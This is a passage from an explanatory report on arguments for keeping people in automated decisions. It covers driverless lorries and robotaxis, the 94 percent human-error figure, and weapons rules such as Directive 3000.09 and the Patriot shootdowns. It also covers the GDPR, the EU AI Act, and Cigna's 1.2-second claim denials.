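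The safety advantage is smaller than the claim that machines do not tire suggests. In an earlier federal study of serious lorry crashes, investigators judged that 13 percent of the lorry drivers had been tired. A machine that drove as well as a rested person would prevent at most about that share of the crashes, and less in practice, since some tired drivers crashed for other reasons.

### What the 94 percent measured

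Advocates of driverless vehicles often say that human error causes 94 percent of crashes. The number comes from a survey by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Its investigators examined 5,470 crashes involving cars and other light vehicles between 2005 and 2007, and Santokh Singh summarised the results in 2015.

For each crash, the investigators chose one "critical reason", often the last failure in the events leading to the crash. They assigned that reason to a driver in 94 percent of crashes, to a vehicle in 2 percent and to the road or weather in 2 percent, and could not tell in the rest. Singh warned readers not to treat the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault.

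In the earlier example, a driver comes over a rise at motorway speed and finds stationary traffic too close ahead. An investigator might well record that she was driving too fast for the conditions, but a lower speed limit, a warning sign or a flatter road could also have prevented the crash. In 2022 Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, criticised the use of the figure because it shifts responsibility from everyone else to the driver.

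The survey also cannot show how a machine would have driven, because it covers only crashes and not the far more numerous occasions when a person avoided one. If a machine prevented 80 of the 94 crashes in every 100 that are blamed on drivers, but caused 20 that a person would have avoided, 40 crashes would remain, a reduction of 60 percent. The reduction could also exceed 94 percent, since a cautious machine might safely handle some burst tyres and icy bends that a person would not.

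In 2020, Alexandra Mueller and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reanalyzed crashes from the same survey. They estimated that a vehicle with perfect perception that never became drowsy or ill, but otherwise drove like a person, would avoid only about a third of them. To prevent most of the others, it would also have to drive more slowly and leave longer gaps than people do. Driverless-car companies replied that they program their cars to obey speed limits.

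Drivers who had fallen asleep or become ill accounted for about 7 percent of the driver-related crashes. That figure is probably too low to reflect the full role of fatigue, because the survey did not cover crashes between midnight and 6 a.m., when drivers are most likely to fall asleep.

### What driverless cars have shown

Counting crashes per mile is a much better test. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, published a comparison of its record over 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with estimates for human drivers in the same places. Waymo's cars were in 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists, and 85 percent fewer that caused serious injury or death.

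Waymo chose the method and has an interest in the result. People also fail to report many minor crashes, so the researchers estimated how many were missing from the human figures. But the gap is large, and it also appears in crashes that set off an airbag, which are harder to hide. A separate study with the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles and found 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injury.

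Waymo's study covered too few miles to compare its cars' death rate with that of human drivers. At the American average of about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused fewer than one death over that distance. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

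The results also come from cars on city streets in mostly good weather. A loaded lorry at motorway speed needs far more room to stop than a car in a city, and driverless lorries have a much shorter record. Aurora began running them between Dallas and Houston in 2025 and had covered about 100,000 driverless miles by October. The robotaxi results are strong evidence that automated driving can be safer than human driving, but each new kind of vehicle and road needs its own safety figures.

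### The safety operator in California

In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill, AB 316, to require a trained person aboard driverless vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. It would also have stopped officials, until 2029, from considering permits to run these vehicles without one, according to Safety+Health's *California governor vetoes bill banning driverless trucks*. The Teamsters, the lorry drivers' union, sponsored the bill. According to Fortune (2023), a state union leader estimated that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs and called driverless lorries dangerous.

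Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that existing law already gave the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) enough power to regulate the technology. He vetoed a nearly identical bill, AB 2286, a year later. In the California Governor's Office's *AB 2286 Veto Message* (2024), he promised to keep working on safety, worker protection and jobs, and compared California with 35 jurisdictions, including neighbouring Arizona and Nevada. Neither reason bears on whether a safety operator prevents crashes.

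The evidence is mixed on whether keeping a person in the driver's seat makes automated vehicles safer. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the car's safety operator was looking at a phone. Federal investigators blamed the operator's inattention and Uber's poor supervision of its operators. Such lapses are likely when the car rarely needs help, because people's attention declines during long periods of monitoring (the vigilance decrement). Still, weeks after Aurora began its driverless truck service, the manufacturer Paccar asked it to put an observer back in the driver's seat. Aurora agreed but maintained that its system did not need one.

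Requiring a safety operator would also remove most of the commercial reason for automating the lorry. The company would still pay a wage, and if the limits on hours applied to the operator, the lorry would stop whenever the operator had to rest. This is an advantage for the union, and protecting jobs is a legitimate aim. Legislators who share that aim could compare the requirement with retraining or compensation. Legislators concerned with safety should ask how many crashes an operator would prevent.

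California's DMV opened the state to driverless heavy lorries on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A company has to complete up to 500,000 test miles and submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. A "remote driver", who drives the vehicle from a distance, needs a special permit, while a "remote assistant", who helps in other ways, needs only a driving licence, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

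The mileage requirement is a modest test of safety. American lorries are involved in roughly 1.8 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so an average human driver would have about a 1 percent chance of being in one over 500,000 miles. A lorry ten times as dangerous would still have about a 91 percent chance of covering that distance without one. The argument that the lorries are safe therefore has to rest mainly on the safety case.

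Serious accidents are so rare that the result often depends on who has to supply the proof. The FRA kept its rule without accident figures, but a large railway that wants to remove its conductors must show that safety will not suffer. EASA also puts the burden of proof on those who want to remove a person. California asks for proof about the vehicle but does not require a person aboard. AB 316 would have required one until 2029, whatever the proof.

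EASA plans to test new equipment while both pilots are still in the cockpit, which could produce better evidence. An airline could record how often a drowsiness monitor and the second pilot each notice or miss a problem. A railway could do the same with its conductors and the equipment meant to replace them. Airlines and railways would have to pay for both the person and the machine for some years, and the tests would reveal little about the rarest failures, although simulators could reproduce some of them.

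## How has the argument been used in weapons policy?

Armed forces argue for automation mostly on grounds of speed, and their clearest case is a ship under missile attack. An anti-ship missile flying 5 metres above the waves stays hidden behind the curve of the earth until it is close. If the ship's radar is $h_r$ metres above the sea and the missile is at height $h_m$, the radar can first see it at a distance, in kilometres, of about

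$$d \approx 4.12\left(\sqrt{h_r} + \sqrt{h_m}\right)$$

With the radar at 20 metres, that distance is about 28 kilometres. Suppose the ship's interceptors average 600 metres per second and must hit the missile at least 2 kilometres from the ship, and the crew need three seconds to see whether an interceptor has worked. The table gives the time budget for a missile flying just below the speed of sound and for one flying at about two and a half times the speed of sound.

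| Time after the missile appears | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Missile reaches the ship | 92 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Last moment to launch a single interceptor | 82 seconds | 27 seconds |
| Last moment to launch the first, leaving time for a second | 73 seconds | 12 seconds |

The radar needs some of those 12 seconds to confirm that it has found a missile, so a person would have perhaps five seconds to understand the warning and approve the launch. An enemy can also fire many missiles at once. If eight of the slower ones arrived together, a crew approving launches one by one would have about nine seconds for each.

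A navy can sometimes get more warning instead of automating. A radar aircraft at 9,000 metres could detect the same missile up to 400 kilometres away, which would give up to 22 minutes of warning for the slower one. But a ship can't always count on having an aircraft overhead.

Two disasters in the Persian Gulf illustrate the difficulty. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship carried Phalanx, a gun that can find and shoot at missiles by itself, but the crew had left it on standby. In July 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. People made the decisions in both cases, and the *Vincennes* crew had only a few minutes and were also fighting Iranian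 boats. Automation would probably have helped the *Stark*, but it may not have saved the airliner, because the system would have had to identify the aircraft as civilian, not just detect that it was climbing.

### Dull, dirty and dangerous

The American military's older slogan for unmanned aircraft was that they should do the "dull, dirty and dangerous" jobs. The Pentagon's 2005 roadmap for these aircraft gave the example of dull work done by bomber crews who flew 30-hour round trips from Missouri to Serbia in 1999. Its examples of dirty jobs included flying through the clouds of nuclear tests, which the military had done with unpiloted aircraft in the 1940s. "Dull" is the argument from fatigue, while the other two concern the risk to the crew.

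These are good reasons to take the pilot out of the aircraft, but they have little to do with who decides to fire. A remote pilot is safe and can hand over to a colleague after a few hours, which a bomber crew over the Atlantic cannot do. She may still spend those hours watching an empty road, so fatigue remains a reason to automate the watching. Cost and jamming create pressure to automate the decision to fire as well. An air force that needs a crew for each drone can afford fewer drones, and a drone whose radio link is jammed must either abandon its mission or continue without its pilot.

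### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on these weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets an operator has selected, even if it steers itself to them. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous one that a person can stop, so that person is on the loop.

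All of these weapons must allow their commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The same phrase appears in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). The think tank CNAS (2023) describes it as a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations.

The phrase concerns how engineers design the weapon and does not require anyone to approve each target. A commander who sends a weapon to attack enemy radars in one valley for one hour might satisfy it by choosing the valley, the hour and the type of target. American diplomats explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and that judgment need not mean manual control. The directive does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for missing a chance to clear up the ambiguity.

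The surrounding paragraphs set more specific requirements. The military must test the weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon can't finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or request the operator's input. Operators need training, a display that shows what the system is doing, and a clear way to switch it off. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before use. People make the judgement early, as they do with the limits on trading firms.

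The senior review has an exception based on speed. It covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided they target equipment and not people. The rule on human judgment, the tests and the legal reviews still apply. But the supervisor of a ship's automatic defences can do little in 12 seconds, so her most useful decisions are whether to switch to automatic mode before an attack and when to switch it off.

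A neighbouring exception covers the defence of unmanned vehicles without mentioning time-critical attacks, so the argument from speed has apparently become unnecessary there. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since legislated on notification of such waivers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (AGORA).

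Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon says that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities. But the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can attack without an operator's approval.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The speed exception was written for weapons such as the Patriot air-defence system, which had already shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American Patriot units also engaged nine ballistic missiles in that invasion, and the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged those engagements a success in its 2005 report on the system.

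On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado returning from a mission. The software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, diving at the battery. The crew sent an electronic challenge and got no reply, possibly because the aircraft's identification equipment had failed. The crew's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they couldn't compare their picture with that of other units. According to the British inquiry, they had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men aboard the Tornado. The inquiry found that the crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats, not on spotting false alarms.

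After that, Patriot units became more cautious, but on 2 April their screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped draft the 2012 directive, describes what followed in his book *Army of None*. An officer ordered a battery to bring its launchers from standby to ready. She had not ordered it to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and launched interceptors, which hit an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

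The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The Board thought this approach might suit a heavy missile attack, but the crews in Iraq faced nine missiles among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Even if the software had misclassified only one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. The Board recommended more operator involvement and changes to the software, displays and training.

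John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, reached a similar view in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Testers had known for years that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but crews did not get better training as a result. He argued that supervising an automatic system takes more expertise than operating a manual one.

The Tornado's crew died partly because of automation bias. But a more sceptical operator would still have had only the same radar track and a minute to study it. If the classification had been right, waiting could have killed her and everyone around her. A link to other radars, or a rule keeping launchers on standby when no missile attack was likely, would have helped more than telling her to be sceptical. The second shootdown shows that switching launchers to standby is a weak safeguard if the crew don't understand what will happen when they switch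 back.

### Pressure to move faster

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The order calls for systems that respect the chain of command and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. It does not repeat the phrase about human judgment. The Pentagon had not released a new version by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force.

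In April the US military approved a new targeting doctrine that describes a move from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them while humans monitor, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine gives the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI as reasons why the military "may require" completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not choose or strike targets by itself.

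In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied the argument from speed to the approval process for weapons that shoot down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, his order requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, says legal reviews should take no more than 10 days, and requires anyone who rejects a request to sign an explanation. Months of waiting can leave a base undefended, so counting delay as a risk is reasonable. But the order makes refusing a request more work than approving it, when a tired or busy reviewer needs refusing to be easier.

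The Pentagon may not have enough people for this faster pace. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a congressional watchdog's survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. The office that teaches the Pentagon's own AI guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command with near-term deadlines, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

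### If a rival removes the delay

The doctrine's reference to adversaries is an argument about competition, similar to the one that sped up trading. Suppose two equal forces each wait ten seconds for a person to approve a shot, and each wins half of their encounters. If only one side stops waiting, it wins 80 percent. Each side therefore does better by removing the person, whether the other side keeps waiting (80 percent instead of 50) or stops (50 percent instead of 20). If both stop, they have the same odds as before, but nobody checks the shots.

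The usual reply is that both sides could agree to keep the delay, but such an agreement would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell from outside whether a weapon's software waits for a person, and an update could quickly remove the wait. Limits on things an opponent can see, such as where the weapons operate or what they attack, would be easier to enforce. States have occasionally banned a weapon before it came into wide use, as they did with blinding lasers in 1995.

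States can also slow encounters down. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to stop their warships and aircraft from harassing each other at sea, which gave captains fewer sudden decisions to make. Distance, shelters and radar aircraft likewise reduce the sudden decisions that commanders of a base face. These protections for bases cost money and sometimes give up a military advantage, but they work even if a rival cheats.

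The example also assumes that ten seconds matter, and often they don't. IANS, citing *The Washington Post*, reports that the American military used a chatbot made by Anthropic to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. Even at that rate, one target every 86 seconds, 21 reviewers working at any one time could check them all if each check took half an hour. Some targets, such as mobile launchers, would move in that half hour, but buildings would not. For buildings, the obstacle is the number of trained reviewers, and an attacker who chooses when to start can usually train them first.

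Finally, removing the person can harm the faster side. Patriot's errors endangered friendly aircraft, and during the same campaign an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar, mistaking it for an enemy's. If such mistakes do more harm than the extra ten seconds do good, neither side has a reason to remove the person. Nobody outside the armed forces has good figures on either the harm or the benefit, so the argument about rivals is plausible but hard to test.

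### A false warning in 1983

Delay matters most with nuclear weapons. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when the satellite system reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. Missiles from the United States would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and Soviet leaders would have needed much of that time to decide how to respond. Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. It later emerged that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missiles.

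He expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, he knew the satellite system was new, and ground radars showed nothing. He said afterwards that he had not been sure. Unlike the crew that shot down the Tornado, he had evidence besides the satellite warning and a few minutes to think about it.

Base rates also favoured waiting. If a warning system gives a false alarm once in 10 years and a real attack comes once in 500 years, the odds are 50 to 1 that any given alarm is false. Petrov could not have known such numbers, and tension between the two countries was high that month. His story does not prove that he prevented a war, since his superiors might also have doubted a report of five missiles. People remember this one case because human judgement worked.

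Leaders' time to decide depends partly on their own weapons. A country whose missiles sit in known silos may feel it has to launch them before they are destroyed, while one with missiles on submarines can wait for the first explosion and still retaliate. Automation can also give leaders more time. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system meant to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. Its defenders argued that leaders who trusted it would feel less pressure to act on an uncertain warning. But the system adds its own risk of error, and in most accounts its designers left the final launch to a crew in a bunker.

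In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is short and not binding, and neither side can verify the other's compliance. It covers the decision but not the warning systems that inform it. In 2022 the United States had promised more for its own forces: human involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out such a decision. Human involvement in informing the decision matters because Petrov's satellites could have misled a leader who had full control of the launch.

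### What Geneva left open

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. On 21 November 2026 they agreed in Geneva to spend 2027 and 2028 writing a text on these weapons. They will decide its legal form only after finishing it, according to Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟*. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Countries have not agreed in advance to ban any kind of weapon.

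About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, saying that existing laws of war are enough. The convention works by consensus, so any one of them could block the protocol.

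The United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026), and Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. Diplomats from the two countries had already removed several safeguards from a draft in September, including a requirement that people review targets identified by AI before an attack. The draft still says that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement.

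The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on the type of target, the area and the length of time, plus a way to switch the weapon off. It points out that a soldier who surrenders becomes protected within seconds, and that recognising a surrender may depend on understanding a gesture. Speed is therefore an argument both for and against automation, since a weapon that selects a target quickly may also have to call off the attack quickly.

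The argument from speed is strongest for weapons such as a ship's automatic defence against missiles, which would probably remain legal under the ICRC's proposals. It fires near the ship, during an attack, and its crew can turn it off. Directive 3000.09 also treats the defence of crews against incoming weapons as a special case. The harder disagreement is over weapons that search for people or vehicles, because the attacker usually chooses when to use them and so has a weaker claim to be short of time.

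Campaigners see the two years as a delay during which the weapons will spread. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the agreement a "significant achievement" while conceding that others would view it less favorably. If the need for consensus keeps blocking a treaty, willing countries could write one outside the convention, as they did with landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and a similar one on autonomous weapons might not bind the rivals most worried about each other's speed.

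## Which reasons for a human decision do not depend on speed, fatigue or cost?

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object to them even if the weapons never hit the wrong target, because they believe that only a person should decide to kill someone. Measurements of speed, fatigue and cost cannot answer that objection, because they only show how quickly a result arrives, how much its quality varies over the day and what it costs. If the bank's loan program were instant, free and as accurate as the best officer, all three reasons would favour the program, and anyone who still wanted an officer would have to want her for something other than better approvals and refusals.

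### What a person in the loop might be for

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that lawmakers might have in mind when they require a person. Lawmakers rarely state which role they want, so nobody can check afterwards whether the person is filling it. The table applies the roles to the loan officer. The last column, which is not from the paper, sorts the roles by whether a better machine could take them over.

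| Role | What the officer does | Could a machine take it over? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Changes wrong, unsuitable or biased decisions | Mostly |
| Resilience | Takes over when the program fails | Yes, if the backup fails independently |
| Interface | Enters the applicant's details and explains the result | Mostly |
| Friction | Slows lending down | Yes, with a built-in delay |
| Justificatory | Gives the applicant reasons | Partly |
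| Dignitary | Treats the applicant as a person, not a record | Disputed |
| Accountability | Answers for the decision | No |
| "Warm body" | Keeps her job | No, by definition |
| Stand-in | Shows that the bank has done something | No, but she may achieve nothing either |

Crootof and her co-authors divide correction into fixing factual mistakes, countering bias and adjusting a general result to an unusual case. For example, a program that estimates the risk of an operation may assume that the patient will accept a blood transfusion, which a Jehovah's Witness would refuse. A better program could ask about this. But in some unusual cases, the decision is whether to make an exception to the rule. A program can learn how officers usually decide, but somebody still has to judge whether the usual decision is fair.

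The professors suggest that regulators could reduce the risks of high-frequency trading by requiring a person to approve each trade, which would add friction. But the Chicago exchange's five-second halt in 2010 slowed trading without human approval. If a regulator only wants delay, a timer is cheaper and more consistent than a person.

The "warm body" role exists to protect jobs, so a machine that replaces the worker can't fill it. The Social Science Research Council describes human-in-the-loop laws as vital to unions facing job losses. Crootof and colleagues warn that the warm body role puts the worker's interests ahead of those of the people the system affects. For example, keeping a doctor in the loop may injure patients if the machine performs better without her.

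The abilities an officer needs depend on her role. To correct errors, she must be able to change the result. To explain the result, she must understand how the program reached it, but she doesn't need the power to change it. If the bank only wants someone to blame, she needs neither ability.

### Whose reasons are they?

A machine can now write the reasons for a decision. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), Nevada planned to use AI to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. The program would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee would review and sign the recommendation. If the referee disagreed, they would revise it and the agency would investigate the discrepancy.

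The reasons in the draft might be good, and a claimant could use them to appeal. But the referee would be signing reasons she had not worked out herself, after at most a few minutes with the file. She would struggle to answer a follow-up question or notice that a new fact undermined the reasons. The procedure also makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. Investigating disagreements is a sensible way to find the program's faults, provided the agency also rechecks some of the rulings its referees simply signed.

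Crootof and her co-authors cite a 2021 study in which people considered a legal decision less legitimate the more AI contributed to it. But it mattered far more whether someone had gathered the data for that decision or a third party had pooled it from elsewhere. Some of people's discomfort with automated decisions may therefore have little to do with the absence of a human.

### The moral crumple zone

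Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and nobody had enough control over it to deserve the blame. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes "meaningful human control" as an attempt to close this gap by asking how much influence and awareness a person needs. An organisation can appear to close it for much less money by putting someone's name on each decision.

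The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone". A car's front end crumples to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the system and the people who designed, bought or deployed it.

*Humans in the Loop* discusses the American destroyer *John S. McCain*, which collided with another ship in August 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain ran its new navigation system in manual mode because it had proved prone to errors. He did not know that manual mode removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer the steering between stations without realising it. The Navy charged him with homicide, and he eventually pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. Nobody who developed or deployed the system is known to have faced any consequences, and the Navy committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified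 version.

The captain had real authority over his ship, so he was not simply a scapegoat. The safety operator of the Uber test car in Tempe was not blameless either. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, whereas prosecutors had decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. In both cases the operator performed badly in a job that someone else had designed and that people tend to do badly.

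Crootof and colleagues reasonably propose that an operator may fairly bear responsibility if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A loan officer who has 15 seconds for each file fails this test because she lacks the time. Somebody must answer for the bank's decisions, because a program cannot pay compensation or go to prison. But that can be the bank or the executive who chose to use the program, so accountability does not require an officer for every decision.

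### A right to a human decision?

According to *The right to human decision*, governments with authority over most of the world's population have endorsed some version of this right. One version might let an applicant appeal a program's refusal to a human reviewer, and another might let the applicant opt out before the program decides. The strictest version would legally bar machines from making certain decisions at all.

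Defenders of human decisions argue that deciding a person's future by program reduces her to her data and denies her the chance to tell her own story. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, also object to the argument that machines must be an improvement because people judge so badly. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which a comparison of error rates would miss.

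In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American law professor Aziz Huq considers the justifications for such a right and rejects each of them. His test case is that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing help after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. A conscientious employee found the mistake. Huq accepts that her case is troubling but asks what would happen if everyone had the right to such a review.

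For tasks that both can do, Huq argues, machines generally make fewer errors, and people who can overrule them often make the results worse. Studies of probation officers found that their changes to risk scores lowered accuracy. He also cites federal sentencing, where judges had to follow a simple formula until the Supreme Court gave them more discretion in 2005. Differences between judges then grew. By one estimate, a defendant could receive a sentence six months longer depending on which judge took the case. (Wider differences do not prove that the sentences were less just, as Huq concedes.)

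Limiting review to people who lose may not help. Better-off and better-informed people are more likely to appeal, and some will appeal without a good case. Suppose a benefits program refuses 1,000 claims, 40 of them wrongly, and 100 people appeal, including 20 of the 40. If a reviewer grants 16 of those 20 appeals but also 20 of the other 80, the number of mistakes rises from 40 to 44.

Huq doubts the argument from dignity too, because a claimant may find it more humiliating for a stranger to examine her failings than for a program to do so. He suggests a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision instead of a right to a human one. The system making the decision would use sound data and be tested and corrected. He would not use machines where there is too little data or where a decision has a moral component. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* takes up his proposal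 and suggests that public preferences for human decisions may fade in time.

The appeals are still worthwhile in the benefits example if a wrongful refusal does more than 1.25 times as much harm as a wrongful payment. That seems likely when the refusal could make someone lose her home. Huq also argues that a claimant's new reasons often can't matter, because the law fixes in advance which facts are relevant. But Taylor's problem was that the facts were wrong, as they were for people who received Robodebt letters. A fixed rule makes it more important that claimants can challenge the facts, although a good online form might let them do that as well as an official would.

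The claim about participation is harder to settle. Huq admits in a footnote that he may not have a complete response to the view that the state's authority depends on citizens taking part in decisions about them, though he does not find that view compelling. Anyone who does will want a hearing even if it changes few outcomes, and accuracy figures will not change their mind. But they should want someone who listens to the claimant, which an official who silently approves the program's output does not do.

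### Europe's rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the European Union since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. A firm may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary or the person explicitly consents. The person can then ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law can also authorise automation if it includes suitable safeguards.

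Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, a token human review does not count. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The word "solely" weakens Article 22. It is debatable how far the article covers decisions that are "largely" automated, according to *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025). Its predecessor remained a dead letter, according to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

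The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. According to the National Law Review, the court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this relied on the German court's factual finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The Court of Justice was also worried that applicants would otherwise lose their protection, since the rules would not cover the firm making the score.

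A bank therefore can't rely on an officer who always follows the score, but the court did not state how often she must depart from the score. If she agrees with 98 refusals out of 100, she may be following the score blindly, or the scores may be accurate. A rule based on agreement rates might encourage a bank to overturn a few refusals just to lower its rate. It would be more informative to ask what she looked at besides the score, and whether she could have learned anything that would change the result.

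Contesting a decision also takes evidence. In 2025 the court ruled in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet that people can demand an explanation of how a system used their data. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that an applicant should also be able to see the values the system used for her, add missing information, and test a limited number of alternative inputs. She should also know whether equally good models would have disagreed about her. A human reviewer with the same evidence would be better able to reconsider the refusal.

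Britain inherited Article 22 but loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Firms may now make significant decisions automatically on more grounds, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. Firms must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations on what qualifies. So a person will usually review a decision only after it is made, and only if someone asks. This saves money, but it helps only people who know they can ask for a review and have the time to do so.

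Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems, which include programs that assess people's creditworthiness, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to intervene, watch for anomalies, interpret the output, guard against relying on it too much, and disregard, override or reverse it. Most systems don't need a person's approval for each decision, although the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match from remote facial recognition.

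Mitchell and her co-authors object that such frameworks do not address whether overseers can realistically do all this for each decision. A supplier can provide an override button and a warning about automation bias, but it cannot ensure that a reviewer is attentive. The organisation using the system has to assign competent, trained people with the necessary authority. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

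### A doctor's signature in 1.2 seconds

Many American states already required a doctor to take part when an insurer refused to pay for care it considered medically unnecessary. In March 2023 ProPublica reported how the insurer Cigna met that requirement. A program compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it. When the two did not match, the program passed the claim to company doctors, who signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

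That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. Five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours. Cigna replied that it used the program for common, fairly cheap procedures, to pay doctors faster, and that nobody lost care because the review came after treatment. But patients could still get the bill, and former employees told ProPublica that the company knew many would pay it rather than appeal.

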